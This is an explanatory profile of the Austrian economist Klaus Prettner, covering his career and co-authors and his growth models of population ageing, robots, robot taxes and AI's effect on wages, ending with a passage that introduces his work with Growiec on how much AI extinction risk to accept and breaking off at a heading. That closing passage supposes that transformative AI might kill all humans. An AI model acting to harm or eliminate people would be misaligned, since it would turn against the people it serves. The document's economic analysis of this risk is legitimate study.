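# Klaus Prettner: economist of demography, automation and growth

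## Career, posts and co-authors

Klaus Prettner (born 1982) is an Austrian economist who builds mathematical models of long-run economic growth. Since September 2020 he has been a professor at the Vienna University of Economics and Business (WU), which lists his field as macroeconomics and digitalization. Of his three main research questions, he has worked longest on whether an economy can keep growing when its population ages or shrinks. At the end of the 2010s he began to publish on who gains and who loses when machines take over work. Since 2025 he has also asked, with the Polish economist Jakub Growiec, how much risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) a society should accept in return for faster growth.

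Prettner's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists 80 articles in peer-reviewed journals up to April 2026, and he wrote only four of them alone. The order of his posts partly explains who his co-authors are.

### From Vienna to Harvard and back

Prettner studied at the University of Vienna, where he took master's degrees in economics (October 2006) and statistics (July 2007) and then a doctorate in economics (July 2009). RePEc Genealogy, an online register of economists' supervisors, lists Robert M. Kunst as his adviser. Anyone can propose changes to the register, so it is not strong evidence by itself, but Prettner and Kunst published a paper together in 2012 on the links between the Austrian and German economies. Neither the register nor Prettner's CV gives the title of his thesis. Judging by his early papers, it could have been about how economies affect their neighbours and trading partners,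 the theme of his first journal article, or about the economics of ageing.

Prettner joined the Austrian Academy of Sciences in March 2008 as a research assistant in population economics and was a postdoctoral researcher there from October 2009 until May 2012. Two months before he arrived, Alexia Prskawetz had started a four-year project at the Academy, funded with €517,700 from the Vienna Science and Technology Fund (WWTF). WWTF's project page, *Agglomeration processes in ageing societies*, describes a plan to study how ageing changes the way people and firms cluster in space. Prettner spoke at the project's workshop in January 2010 and later published on the same subject. In 2008 he also had a contract to write a survey of demographic change in growth models, and he and Prskawetz published a survey with nearly that title in 2010. Their collaboration therefore probably dates from 2008, and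 it has produced six of the 80 articles.

His work with Michael Kuhn most likely also began at the Academy. Kuhn belongs to the Academy's Vienna Institute of Demography and to the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna. By 2012 the two had written a working paper on health care and growth. *Rising Longevity, Increasing the Retirement Age, and the Consequences for Knowledge-based Long-run Growth* (2022) still lists the demography institute as an address for both men, long after it had stopped employing Prettner. Kuhn co-wrote 24 of the 80 articles.

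Prettner's *Population ageing and endogenous economic growth* (2009) dates from his Academy years. The demography institute issued it in August 2009, one month after his doctorate. When the *Journal of Population Economics* published it as *Population aging and endogenous economic growth* (2012), his addresses were those of his next two moves, the Center for Population and Development Studies at Harvard and the University of Göttingen.

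Prettner spent March 2011 to February 2012 at the Harvard center, on leave from the Academy. The Max Kade Foundation gave him an individual grant of 51,200 US dollars for the year, for research on demography and long-run growth. There he began to work with David Bloom, an economist at Harvard's school of public health (now the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health). In 2011 Prettner took a short contract with the school and the World Economic Forum to help estimate what chronic diseases cost the world economy, and Bloom was the lead author of the resulting report. Prettner, Bloom and Strulik's *Declining fertility and economic well-being*, a theoretical paper, followed in January 2012. Harvard's Program on the Global Demography of Aging published it in its working paper series, as well as Prettner and Canning's *Increasing life expectancy and optimal retirement*. Bloom has since become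 Prettner's most frequent co-author, with 28 of the 80 articles, and the two wrote a textbook on automation in 2020.

Holger Strulik, a growth economist at Göttingen, was the third author of the January 2012 paper. Prettner became an assistant professor at Göttingen in May 2012, after they had begun working together. He was at the Chair of Macroeconomics and Development, according to the university's alumni page *Prof. Dr. Klaus Prettner*. He left in August 2014, but he and Strulik kept writing together, first on fertility, education and trade and then on robots. Göttingen's working paper series included joint papers by them in 2013 and 2018, according to the page *Klaus Prettner* on IDEAS, a large catalogue of economics papers. Strulik co-wrote eight of the 80 articles.

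Prettner also lectured in mathematical economics at the Vienna University of Technology (TU Wien) from September 2010, and continued throughout his Göttingen appointment. TU Wien gave him a tenure-track post in September 2014, and he completed his habilitation there that November. The habilitation is a second, post-doctoral qualification and the traditional route to a professorship in German-speaking countries. His habilitation thesis, *Analyzing the long-run growth effects of demographic change in modern knowledge-based economies*, consists of six papers. The university's repository dates the thesis to 2013, a year before the date in his CV, perhaps because the procedure took that long.

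TU Wien also connects Prettner with Emanuel Gasteiger, his co-author on a robot tax paper that the university's economics series issued in 2020. The two had an older connection through Kunst, whom RePEc Genealogy lists as one of two advisers for Gasteiger's 2011 doctorate at the University of Vienna.

### Hohenheim and WU

In October 2015, aged 32, Prettner became a full professor at the University of Hohenheim in Stuttgart. From January 2017 he was speaker of its research network on Inequality and Economic Policy Analysis (INEPA), and he was the main applicant for a €143,500 grant for the network. He broadened his subject in these years, teaching courses on inequality and on technology and employment, and lecturing on automation at an Austrian science conference in October 2017. The first articles on robots in his publication list date from 2019. He used a model from one of them, a short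 paper he wrote alone, again in his work on AI.

He moved to WU in September 2020 and has directed its bachelor's track in economics since March 2023. He continued to work on demography, leading a project at the Academy of Sciences in 2021 and 2022 on the economic consequences of population decline. He then used €144,000 from a fund of the Austrian National Bank to study whether jobs with a high risk of infection are also jobs that machines could do. In October 2023 he was a guest professor in Bologna and Perugia, invited by Antonio Minniti and Francesco Venturini. In 2024 the three published a working paper on AI and workers' incomes in European regions.

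Growiec, who works at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, is the newest of the main co-authors. He and Prettner did not start working together through a shared post, but both had published models in which a fully automated economy grows about as fast as its stock of machines and computers. Their paper *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) starts from that result. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI leads to human extinction or something comparably bad. Poland's National Science Centre funded the research. The first version appeared in March 2025, and a second joint paper on extinction risk followed that September. The list of 80 articles includes none of their joint papers, but WU's profile of Prettner now lists ten further journal articles from 2026, including the p(doom) paper and one on taxing AI that they wrote with Maciej Szkrobka.

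The count of 80 articles is an imperfect measure of Prettner's standing in growth economics, because about a dozen of them estimate what diseases or injuries cost national economies, often with large medical teams and in journals such as *The Lancet Global Health*. These account for many of his articles with Bloom and Kuhn. The Austrian Economic Association gave Prettner its Young Economist Award in both 2009 and 2010, and the European Regional Science Association gave him its Epainos Award in 2009. WU honoured him for an outstanding publication in 2023 and again in 2025. He has been an associate editor of *The Journal of the Economics of Ageing* since 2015 and is guest editor of a 2026 issue of *Economic Modelling* on AI and data. In an undated profile for the Global Labor Organization, he lists two more associate editorships, at the *Journal of Population Economics* and *Macroeconomic Dynamics*,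 which are missing from his 2026 CV and may have ended.

Since April 2022 he has belonged to the expert pool of the Austrian Productivity Board, a national advisory body. The pool is a list of specialists, and being on it does not make him a board member. Academia Europaea, a Europe-wide academy of scholars, elected him in 2026. In its biography, *Klaus Prettner*, the academy credits him with helping to move population ageing from the edge of growth theory to its centre. An academy is likely to praise a new member, so the claim has to be judged by his papers.

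### The economics behind the models

Those papers share a small set of tools. The basic one is the production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. A common textbook version is

$$Y = K^{1/3} L^{2/3}$$

where $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and $L$ is labour. If the machines double and the workforce stays the same, output rises by about 26 per cent and not by 100, because each machine now has fewer people to run it. Economists call this diminishing returns.

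Capital accumulation is the build-up of machines over time. Each year a society invests part of its output in new capital, while some of the old capital wears out. Under diminishing returns, as the stock grows, more of the investment goes to replacing worn-out machines, until none is left for expansion. Output per person then stops growing unless technology improves.

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, as opposed to the owners of capital. With the formula above, and with firms that compete for workers, it is always two thirds, however many machines there are. But that is a peculiarity of the formula. In general the labour share depends on the elasticity of substitution, written $\sigma$, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of machines, firms respond by using $\sigma$ per cent more machines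 per worker. In the standard formula with a constant elasticity, the ratio of capital income to labour income moves in proportion to

$$(K/L)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

If workers start with two thirds of income and the number of machines per worker quadruples, the labour share stays at 67 per cent when $\sigma$ is 1, the textbook case. It falls to 50 per cent when $\sigma$ is 2, because machines can easily do what workers did. It rises to about 89 per cent when $\sigma$ is 0.5, because the extra machines are of little use without more workers.

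The same number determines whether an economy can grow by accumulating machines alone. Growiec and Prettner explain that it cannot if $\sigma$ is 1 or less. It can if $\sigma$ is above some threshold higher than 1, even if machines are not perfect replacements for people. This is because, when substitution is easy enough, the output from one more machine levels off at a floor. If the part of this output that is invested exceeds the wear on the machine, the stock keeps growing indefinitely. The exact threshold depends on the rest of the model.

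Most of the models also need a discount rate, the yearly rate at which future well-being counts for less than present well-being. At 2 per cent a year, well-being fifty years from now counts for about 37 per cent as much as the same well-being today. In his 2012 ageing paper, Prettner has people add their yearly risk of death to this rate, since they may not live to enjoy what they put off. A 1 per cent risk of death lowers the 37 per cent to 22.

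The last tool is research-driven growth, in which technology improves because firms pay researchers to have new ideas. Prettner combines two versions of it, one by Paul Romer and one by Charles Jones. Both fit a single equation:

$$\dot{A} = \lambda A^{\phi} L_A$$

Here $A$ is the stock of ideas, $\dot{A}$ is the number of new ideas per year, $L_A$ is the number of researchers and $\lambda$ is their productivity. The exponent $\phi$ measures how much old ideas help in finding new ones. In Romer's model $\phi$ is 1, so a fixed number of researchers produces steady growth indefinitely, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate. Jones objected that the data show no such link between the number of researchers and the growth rate. In his version $\phi$ is below 1, so each further percentage gain in technology takes more researchers than the one before, and long-run growth settles at $n/(1-\phi)$,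 where $n$ is the growth rate of the population. If $\phi$ is 0.5 and the population grows by 1 per cent a year, technology grows by 2 per cent a year in the long run. If the population stops growing, long-run technological growth falls to zero.

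## Does a shrinking, ageing population slow growth?

The case for pessimism is short. If ideas come from people, fewer people will have fewer ideas. While populations were growing, economists had little reason to ask what their models implied for a shrinking one. But UN figures from 2019 put fertility in high-income countries at about 1.7 children per woman, and a stable population needs slightly more than two. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, worked out what happens if numbers fall for good. In his model, as long as the population grows, knowledge grows in the long run at the rate

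$$g = \frac{\lambda n}{1-\phi}$$

This is the earlier long-run formula with an added exponent, $\lambda$, which measures how strongly the output of new ideas rises with the number of researchers. The earlier formula used the same letter for researchers' productivity. If $\lambda$ is below 1, some researchers duplicate each other's work. If it is 1, twice as many researchers have twice as many ideas, and the earlier example still holds. With $\phi = 0.5$, population growth of 1 per cent gives long-run growth of 2 per cent, and there is no long-run growth if the population is constant.

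With zero population growth, incomes still rise without limit, though more and more slowly, because a constant population keeps having ideas. A shrinking population produces fewer and fewer new ideas, so knowledge approaches a ceiling. The formula no longer applies, because it would give negative growth and people do not forget what they know. For example, with $\phi$ at 0.5, knowledge now growing by 1 per cent a year and the population shrinking by 0.5 per cent a year, knowledge levels off at four times its present level. Jones thinks that ideas are getting harder to find much faster than this, with $\phi$ at about −1 or −2. If incomes now grow by 1 per cent a year and the population falls by 1 per cent a year, they level off only 60 to 90 per cent above today's. Even under Romer's more favourable assumptions, they level off at 2.7 times today's level. Jones calls this outcome the Empty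 Planet.

People could get richer simply by having more machines each only if the population shrank faster than the machines wore out. Jones puts the rate of population decline at 1 per cent a year or less and the rate at which machines wear out at 3 per cent or more. Importing ideas is a better option for a single country, since growth depends on the number of people in all the countries that produce ideas, but it does not help if the populations of all those countries shrink.

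Jones also lets parents choose how many children to have. They value their descendants but ignore the chance that a child will have an idea that benefits everyone, so they have too few. With numbers meant to resemble rich countries, the population shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year. A social planner, an imagined decision-maker who does what is best for society, would make it grow by 1.16 per cent. That would require people to spend 46 per cent of their time raising children instead of 12.5 per cent, so the result is hard to read as practical advice. After a long enough delay, even the planner would let the population shrink, because an extra child matters less as a source of ideas as the flow of ideas slows. This happens once productivity growth has dropped below about 0.1 per cent a year. Jones stresses that this is "not a forecast", and he names automation and AI among the things that could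 prevent it.

### Longer lives, fewer births

Prettner's 2012 ageing paper considers a milder case, in which people live longer and have fewer children but the population does not shrink. Everyone in his model faces the same yearly risk of death at every age and weighs the wish for children against what they cost. Lower fertility and longer lives have opposite effects on growth, and which effect is larger depends on whether one uses Romer's growth model or Jones's.

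In the Romer version, the population must be constant for growth to be steady, so births and deaths fall together. When fewer people die each year, newborns without savings replace fewer older people who have them. Total consumption can then grow at a given pace with a lower interest rate. The lower rate makes future profits from an invention worth more today, so firms hire more researchers. Because $\phi$ is 1, the extra research raises the growth rate permanently. The effect of longer lives outweighs that of fewer births, so an ageing society grows faster.

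In the Jones version long-run growth depends only on the gap between the birth rate $b$ and the death rate $\mu$:

$$g = \frac{b-\mu}{1-\phi}$$

With $\phi = 0.5$, a birth rate of 2 per cent and a death rate of 1 per cent, growth is 2 per cent a year. If the birth rate drops to 1.5 per cent and nothing else changes, growth halves to 1 per cent. If the death rate also drops by half a percentage point, growth returns to 2 per cent. When people live longer and have fewer children, growth rises only if the death rate falls by more than the birth rate.

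Prettner concluded that ageing does not necessarily hamper technological progress. That is a fair statement about the models, but I would not conclude much more from it, because the favourable result comes mainly from the Romer version, which has the weaker evidence behind it.

The cancelling-out in the Jones version also depends on the assumption that people have children at the same rate throughout their lives, so that a longer life means a larger family. In rich countries, most of the years that people gain come after childbearing age, and these make the population larger for a while but do not change its long-run growth rate. The model also assumes that everyone works until death, so there are no pensions to pay for. Prettner defends this by arguing that having fewer workers per pensioner reduces incomes during the transition but does not affect long-run growth. When deaths exceed births,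 neither version has a steady growth path, so the paper does not resolve Jones's harder case.

### Fewer children, more schooling

In *The Past and Future of Knowledge-based Growth*, Strulik, Prettner and Prskawetz (2012) argue that research depends on human capital, meaning the combined skills and knowledge of all workers, and that this total can grow even while the number of workers falls.

Strulik and colleagues start from a puzzling pattern in data for 67 countries between 1940 and 2000. One percentage point more labour force growth went with 0.89 points less growth in productivity, the part of output that capital and labour do not explain, after allowing for fixed differences between countries and between decades. The estimate for the G-7 countries (without Germany, for lack of data) was similar but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. This is a weak test of Jones's argument, which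 concerns all idea-producing countries together. Strulik and colleagues reply that knowledge spreads less easily across borders than within them, so a country with a growing population should see some of the benefit itself. They also concede that causation could run from productivity to population.

In this explanation, parents divide their income between their own consumption, saving and their children's education, and raising each child takes time away from work. Parents spend nothing on schooling until their income reaches a certain level. As it rises further, they have fewer children and spend more on educating each one.

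The gain in education can outweigh the loss in numbers because parents with fewer children have more time to earn, and they spend part of the extra income on schooling. Suppose a parent could earn 100 by working full time, and has two children who each take up a tenth of that time and cost 10 in schooling. The parent earns 80 and spends 20 on schooling. With one child, the parent earns 90 and spends the same 20 plus part of the extra 10 on schooling, so the child receives more than twice what each of the two would have had. If human capital rises in proportion to spending, the next generation is half as large but has more human capital in total.

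The long-run growth of knowledge is then approximately

$$g = \frac{g_h + (1-\nu)n}{1-\phi}$$

where $g_h$ is the growth of human capital per person and $\nu$ measures how much researchers get in each other's way, so that $1-\nu$ does the job of Jones's $\lambda$. Take $\nu = 0$ and $\phi = 0.5$ as before, let human capital per person grow by 1 per cent a year and let the population shrink by 0.5 per cent. Knowledge grows by (1 − 0.5)/0.5, or 1 per cent a year, where Jones's model would have it grind to a halt.

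The answer now depends on whether human capital per person can keep growing. Jones considers this possibility in a footnote and rejects it. If every generation spends 16 years in school, the value of those years would have to rise by a constant percentage from each generation to the next, for ever. That happens only if existing human capital contributes to new human capital in exact proportion. If it contributes less, growth in human capital fades away, and if it contributes more, growth accelerates without limit. Strulik and colleagues assume this proportionality and admit that their result depends on it. They say that nobody can know whether it will hold for ever, but that it is easier to imagine than a population that never stops growing on a finite planet. This is a good argument against relying on population growth, but it doesn't make their own assumption more likely to be true.

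Their calibration, which fits the model's numbers to the history of the G-7, is also less reassuring than the example. Growth in human capital per person settles at 0.3 per cent a year. Fertility of 1.78 children per woman, with 30 years to a generation, shrinks the population by about 0.4 per cent a year, so total human capital slowly falls. Growth continues because they set $\nu$ at 0.8, which means that losing a tenth of all researchers reduces new ideas by only about 2 per cent. With their value of 0.3 for $\phi$, the formula gives long-run knowledge growth of roughly 0.3 per cent a year. The optimism applies to the next few decades, while better-educated generations are still replacing less educated ones, and the abstract of the 2013 version accordingly uses the phrase "medium-run prospects".

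The two models lead to opposite advice. The planner in Jones's model would subsidise births. In the model of Strulik and colleagues, a return to higher fertility slows growth, because parents who raise more children work less and spend less on educating each one. Productivity growth in their model stays high through the twenty-second century under the UN's low projection of 1.5 children per woman, but falls to almost nothing in the long run under the high projection of 2.5, if fertility rises because parents simply want more children.

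### How much does education make up for?

*Does human capital compensate for population decline?* (2023), by Siskova, Kuhn and colleagues including Prettner and Prskawetz, measures how far countries offset lower fertility with more human capital per person. If fertility falls by 1 per cent, the next generation is 1 per cent smaller, so human capital per person has to rise by 1 per cent to make up for it.

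They used five-year averages from 1965 to 2015 and an index of human capital based on years of schooling and what schooling adds to earnings. They compared each country with itself over time, removed worldwide trends, and controlled for migration, income, trade, investment, corruption and the size of the farm sector. Across 97 countries, a 1 per cent fall in fertility went with a rise of 0.124 per cent in human capital per person, which offsets about an eighth of the loss from having fewer people. If fertility fell by 10 per cent, total human capital in the next generation would still be about 9 per cent lower.

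The effect was weaker in the countries where it matters most. Siskova and colleagues picked the 50 countries with the steepest projected population decline, and in the 20 that had enough data the figure was 0.054 per cent, or about a twentieth of the loss. They then tried four other measures of human capital, which include health as well as schooling. With these, the effect fell to about 0.08 per cent for the full set of countries and disappeared for the countries facing decline, where human capital tended to fall along with fertility, though mostly by amounts that could be due to chance. Emigration may be part of the reason, since educated workers are often the first to leave.

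A WU press release that seems to describe this study is titled *Birth rates are falling, but education and health investments can compensate*. Its opening sentence adds a necessary qualification, "to some extent".

These estimates may be too low. They relate human capital to fertility ten years earlier, but children born then are still at school and not yet in the workforce whose skills the index is meant to measure. Removing worldwide trends also removes any rise in education that all countries shared. Human capital can grow for reasons unrelated to family size, and the reason doesn't matter in the formula above. So the study does not refute the theory of Strulik and colleagues. But it is evidence against the idea that smaller families alone will bring about enough extra education, and it suggests that governments of shrinking countries would have to pay for much of it. A shortage of workers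 also gives firms a reason to install robots, which is a separate way to make up for the shortage.

### What illness costs

Prettner's disease-cost studies with Bloom and Kuhn estimate how much a disease reduces a country's output. They use a "health-augmented macroeconomic model", which starts from a production function like the one described earlier. In the model, disease reduces labour because sick workers produce less and some workers die early. It also reduces capital because people spend money on treatment that they would otherwise save. The economists calculate the country's output with and without the disease, then add up the difference over the years to get the economic burden.

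Under the textbook formula, a disease that removes 1 per cent of the workforce lowers output by about 0.67 per cent at first. Lower output reduces investment, so the capital stock also shrinks and the loss approaches 1 per cent, before counting any treatment costs. Prettner and nine co-authors published a study of this kind, on the worldwide burden of diabetes, in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Such estimates measure how much a disease lowers incomes. They take technological progress as given, so they don't show whether a smaller population will stop producing new ideas.

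## What robots and AI do to wages, inequality and growth

### More robots where workers are scarce

If firms install robots to make up for a shortage of workers, robots should spread faster in countries whose populations grow slowly or shrink. Abeliansky and Prettner (2023) tested this in *Automation and population growth*, using data on 60 countries from 1993 to 2013. They estimate that a 1 per cent increase in population growth is associated with a reduction of about 2 per cent in the growth of robot density, the number of industrial robots per thousand inhabitants. If these figures are read as percentage points, half of the reduction is arithmetic, because the same robots are divided among 1 per cent more people, and the other half fits the theory.

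The working-paper version, *Population Growth and Automation Density* (Abeliansky and Prettner, 2021), contrasts Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, where wages are high, with Mali and Niger, where a robot would be a poor investment. These countries also differ in many other ways. The estimate holds up when Abeliansky and Prettner add standard control variables and change the estimation method, but it is still a correlation. It suggests that ageing countries will have more robots. Whether their people gain depends on how the robots affect wages.

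### A robot that counts as a worker

Prettner (2019), in *A Note on the Implications of Automation for Economic Growth*, added a second kind of capital to the textbook production function:

$$Y = K^{\alpha}(L+P)^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $K$ is traditional capital, such as assembly lines and buildings, which workers need to produce anything. $P$ is automation capital, such as industrial robots. One unit of $P$ does the job of exactly one worker, so the two are perfect substitutes.

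Take $\alpha = 1/3$ and a workforce of 1. Investors buy whichever kind of capital earns more, so where both exist they must earn the same return, and this happens when $P = 2K - 1$. Below half a unit of traditional capital nobody buys robots, and each new machine makes workers more productive and raises their wage. Above that point, every further unit of traditional capital comes with two robots. The amount of traditional capital per worker, human or robotic, then stays at one half, and the wage stays at

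$$w = \tfrac{2}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{1/3} \approx 0.53$$

| Capital | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units: 1 traditional, 1 automation | 1.59 | 0.53 | 33% |
| 5 units: 2 traditional, 3 automation | 3.17 | 0.53 | 17% |
| 5 units, all traditional | 1.71 | 1.14 | 67% |

When total capital rises from 2 to 5, output doubles but the wage stays the same, so the owners of capital receive the whole gain. Without robots, the same 5 units of capital would produce little more than half as much, but workers would earn more than twice as much.

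In this model, robots replace workers so easily that the economy can grow by accumulating machines alone. Each extra unit of capital adds 0.53 units of output, however much capital there already is. If people save a fifth of all income, the capital stock grows for ever as long as less than about 11 per cent of it wears out per period. Slower population growth raises the long-run growth rate, the reverse of Jones's result, because the capital is shared among fewer people.

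Prettner calculated that automation explains around 14 per cent of the fall in the US labour share over recent decades. His model assumed that a fixed share of savings went into robots. Heer and Irmen (2019), in *Automation, Economic Growth, and the Labor Share*, objected that savers would hold both robots and other capital only if the two earned the same return. They argued that this flaw invalidates the main findings, and calculated that the model dramatically overestimates the fall in the US labour share over the last 50 years. Prettner's later papers assume equal returns, as the example above does. Endless growth is still possible under this assumption, so the objection invalidates the 14 per cent estimate but not the underlying mechanism.

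### Who saves

The mechanism also depends on savings to pay for the robots. In the 2019 model, people save part of all their income, including what their robots earn. *Automation, Stagnation, and the Implications of a Robot Tax* (Gasteiger and Prettner, 2020) keeps the same production function and changes only how people save. In this version, people work when young, save for retirement, and spend everything before they die. The young own nothing yet, so all saving comes out of wages.

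At the discount rate of 2 per cent a year that Gasteiger and Prettner use, workers save three eighths of their wages, which in the example above is about 0.2 whether the economy has 2 units of capital or 5. Capital in this model lasts one generation, so the next generation will have only that 0.2, too little even to replace the robots. More robots do not lead to more saving, so automation is, as Gasteiger and Prettner put it, "digging its own grave". A more productive economy could maintain a constant stock of robots but never a growing one.

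They stress that they neither expect stagnation nor think the savers in their model are more realistic than the earlier ones. They argue that an assumption that rarely matters elsewhere in growth economics determines the outcome here.

Gasteiger and Prettner also report that stagnation persists when parents leave bequests. This is less convincing, because it depends on the units they chose. In one version, people pass on three eighths of everything they receive, including both wages and capital income. Capital then grows without limit if one unit returns more than about 2.7 units over a generation. Over 25 years, that is roughly 4 per cent a year, an ordinary rate. But they set productivity to 1, and at that level a unit returns only 0.53, so a robot never earns back what it cost. With a more plausible return, inherited wealth could finance endless growth.

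Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, treat the two kinds of saver as ends of a range. Workers, owners of ordinary capital and owners of AI each save a different fraction of their income. Automation reaches what they call breakaway when the two groups of owners save enough to fund all the investment that further automation needs. From then on, low wages no longer limit it. This can happen even if the latest step in automation reduces output, as long as it shifts enough income from workers to owners who save more of it. Since wealthy people own most capital and save much of the income from it, actual economies are probably closer to the 2019 model than to the one in which only wages are saved.

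### What a robot tax can do

Gasteiger and Prettner also modelled a tax on firms' use of robots, with the revenue given to people of working age. In this version of the model, robots are imperfect substitutes for workers, with an elasticity of substitution of 2. The tax leads firms to buy more traditional machines, which raise wages. Workers save part of their higher wages and of the transfer, so the next generation starts with more capital. A tax of 55 per cent on the cost of using a robot is best for well-being. Much higher rates reduce the return on all capital and eventually lower output.

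A robot tax raises output per worker by at most about 0.1 per cent, because robots make up less than 0.5 per cent of the capital in the simulated economy. No tax rate can start long-run growth, since saving still depends on wages. Gasteiger and Prettner add that their model has no foreign trade. If a single country taxed robots, they might move abroad and the country might then import what they make, so the result applies only to a large bloc, such as all OECD countries together.

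They also took technology as given. *Innovation, automation, and inequality* (Prettner and Strulik, 2020) instead uses a model in which research drives growth. In that model, a robot tax reduces the profit from inventing new machines, so firms do less research, growth slows and later generations are poorer than they would have been. I give this result more weight than the small gain in the other model, because a tax meant to last for decades will surely affect what firms develop.

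Taxing robots also poses the practical problem of deciding what counts as one. Gasteiger, Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *Electricity Use of Automation or How to Tax Robots?*, suggest taxing electricity instead. Meters already measure it, whereas software is hard to count and may have no clear owner. In their model, an electricity tax discourages automation if a dollar's worth of automation capital uses more electricity than a dollar's worth of traditional capital, and encourages it if automation capital uses less.

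Gasteiger and colleagues' evidence that robots meet this condition does not hold up. They compare 2.05 kilowatt-hours per dollar for an industrial robot with 1.54 for all capital in US manufacturing, but the robot figure covers a 14-year lifetime and the manufacturing figure covers only 2018. Per year, the robot uses about 0.15 kilowatt-hours per dollar, a tenth of the manufacturing figure. The true gap is smaller because the manufacturing figure includes fuels other than electricity, but nothing here shows that robots use more electricity per dollar. Gasteiger and colleagues leave the question open for AI. They cite an estimate that data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, which is not a measure of AI's use per dollar invested. Without better measurements, an electricity tax could in effect subsidise robots relative to other capital.

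### Skilled and unskilled workers

Prettner and Strulik drop the assumption that all workers are alike. Their model has high-skilled workers, whom machines help, and low-skilled workers, whom machines replace, and people choose whether to go to college. As machines improve, a degree becomes more valuable and more people get one, while those without one fall further behind. The model therefore predicts that inequality of income and wealth will rise and the labour share will fall as the number of graduates grows.

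In this model, the usual remedies for inequality have side effects, whether the government funds them with a progressive tax on wages or with a robot tax. Redistributing money to people without degrees makes them better off today, but it also reduces the reward for getting a degree, and the economy needs graduates to do its research. Redistribution may still be worth some lost growth, but a policy that narrows the gap in one generation can leave the next with lower incomes.

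Prettner and Bloom's 2020 textbook, *Automation and Its Macroeconomic Consequences*, also covers the case in which robots replace only low-skilled workers. In that case, more robots always raise the skill premium, the ratio of high-skilled to low-skilled wages. High-skilled workers also gain in absolute terms, unless firms can very easily use one group in place of the other.

AI may work the other way round, since it writes reports and code and helps to diagnose diseases. Bloom, Prettner and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the skill premium*, built a model in which robots compete with low-skilled workers and AI with high-skilled ones. AI narrows the skill premium if

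$$\sigma_{\text{AI, high-skilled}} > \sigma_{\text{low-skilled, high-skilled}}$$

AI narrows the skill premium only if it can replace high-skilled workers more easily than low-skilled workers can. If the two elasticities of substitution are equal, AI has no effect on the premium, and if low-skilled workers are the closer substitute, AI widens it.

Bloom and colleagues ran their simulation using US data for 2019, with 58.4 million workers who had at least a bachelor's degree, 98.3 million who did not, and $17.3 billion worth of robots. They set the first elasticity at 2 and the second at 1.5. Without AI, high-skilled workers earn 2.00 times as much as low-skilled ones. The ratio falls to 1.70 when the stock of AI is worth half as much as the robots, 1.62 when it is worth the same, and 1.52 when it is worth twice as much.

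The elasticity of 1.5 is within the range of published estimates, but the value of 2 is their assumption. That assumption determines the direction of the result, so the simulation illustrates the condition but is not evidence that AI meets it. They say that the effect is small if the two elasticities are close, that more robots would offset part of it, and that economists need reliable estimates of both.

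### Narrower wage gaps, more for capital

An example based on Bloom and colleagues' formula shows that AI can make pay more equal and still move income from workers to owners. They do not report wages or the labour share, but their formula and parameters determine both. As AI grows from nothing to twice the value of the robots, low-skilled wages rise by about 12 per cent and high-skilled wages fall by about 15 per cent. Output rises by 24 per cent, but total wages fall by 3 per cent and the labour share drops from 19 to 15 per cent, so the owners of capital and AI receive more than the whole gain. These labour shares are unrealistically low, since the actual US share is close to 60 per cent. The formula gives too much weight to the robots, which already account for more than four fifths of the income from low-skilled work.

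Prettner's 2025 article with Minniti and Venturini, *AI Innovation and the Labor Share in European Regions*, is about this second effect. The labour share and the skill premium measure different things, so both could fall at the same time. Total inequality could rise or fall, depending on how unequal wages are to begin with and how few people own the capital.

### Can wages rise while the labour share falls?

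David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, and the independent researcher B.N. Kausik think that a falling labour share is usually good for wages. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, start from an identity:

$$\text{wage} = \text{labour share} \times \text{output per hour}$$

If the labour share falls from 60 to 57 per cent, wages still rise as long as output per hour grows by more than about 5.3 per cent. They prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per worker. If the actual share is above that level, automation that lowers the share will raise wages.

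They estimate that it is above that level in all twelve rich countries they studied. For the United States, a 1 per cent fall in the labour share, say from 60 to 59.4 per cent, raises the average wage by 2.4 per cent. By their estimate, the falling labour share accounted for about 16 per cent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. In the other eleven countries the share rose slightly on average after 1995, and they calculate that this held wages back.

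The 2019 model leads to the opposite conclusion. With 5 units of capital, the arrival of robots cuts the labour share from 67 to 17 per cent. Output rises by 86 per cent, far too little to offset this, so the wage falls by more than half. The main difference is how far machines can replace workers. Autor and Kausik treat all capital as one kind and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for the other countries, which means machines and workers mostly complement each other. Prettner's model assumes that robots can work without people. Estimates from past decades, when few machines could do a whole job, may be a poor guide to the effects of machines that can.

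Another reason to doubt the figure of 2.4 is technical. Autor and Kausik's formula for the wage effect contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked, in dollars. Measuring capital in thousands of dollars instead makes that logarithm negative and can change the sign of the estimated effect, but a real effect on wages cannot depend on the unit of measurement. The identity is still correct, and so is the warning that a falling labour share does not prove that wages are falling. But the claim that further automation would raise wages in all twelve countries needs better support.

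Autor and Kausik limit their claim to average wages, so some workers can lose while the average rises. They also assume that technology or investment causes the fall in the labour share. If the share falls because firms gain the power to charge higher prices or pay workers less, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall too.

To get better evidence, researchers would need to track output per hour and pay in the same firms or regions before and after they adopt AI. If output per hour rises by a larger factor than the labour share falls, Autor and Kausik are right about AI. If output rises and pay stays flat, the 2019 model is closer to the truth. If profits rise and output per hour does not, market power is the more likely cause. Researchers would also need to separate pay by education to show whether AI replaces graduates as easily as Bloom and colleagues assume.

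## How much extinction risk from AI is worth taking?

In the automation models, people still decide what the machines do. Growiec and Prettner drop that assumption in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They consider transformative AI (TAI), which does every economically valuable task better than humans and so could automate all labour. Such AI might make people immensely rich or kill them all. They ask how large a chance of extinction a society should accept for that wealth.

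### Four steps

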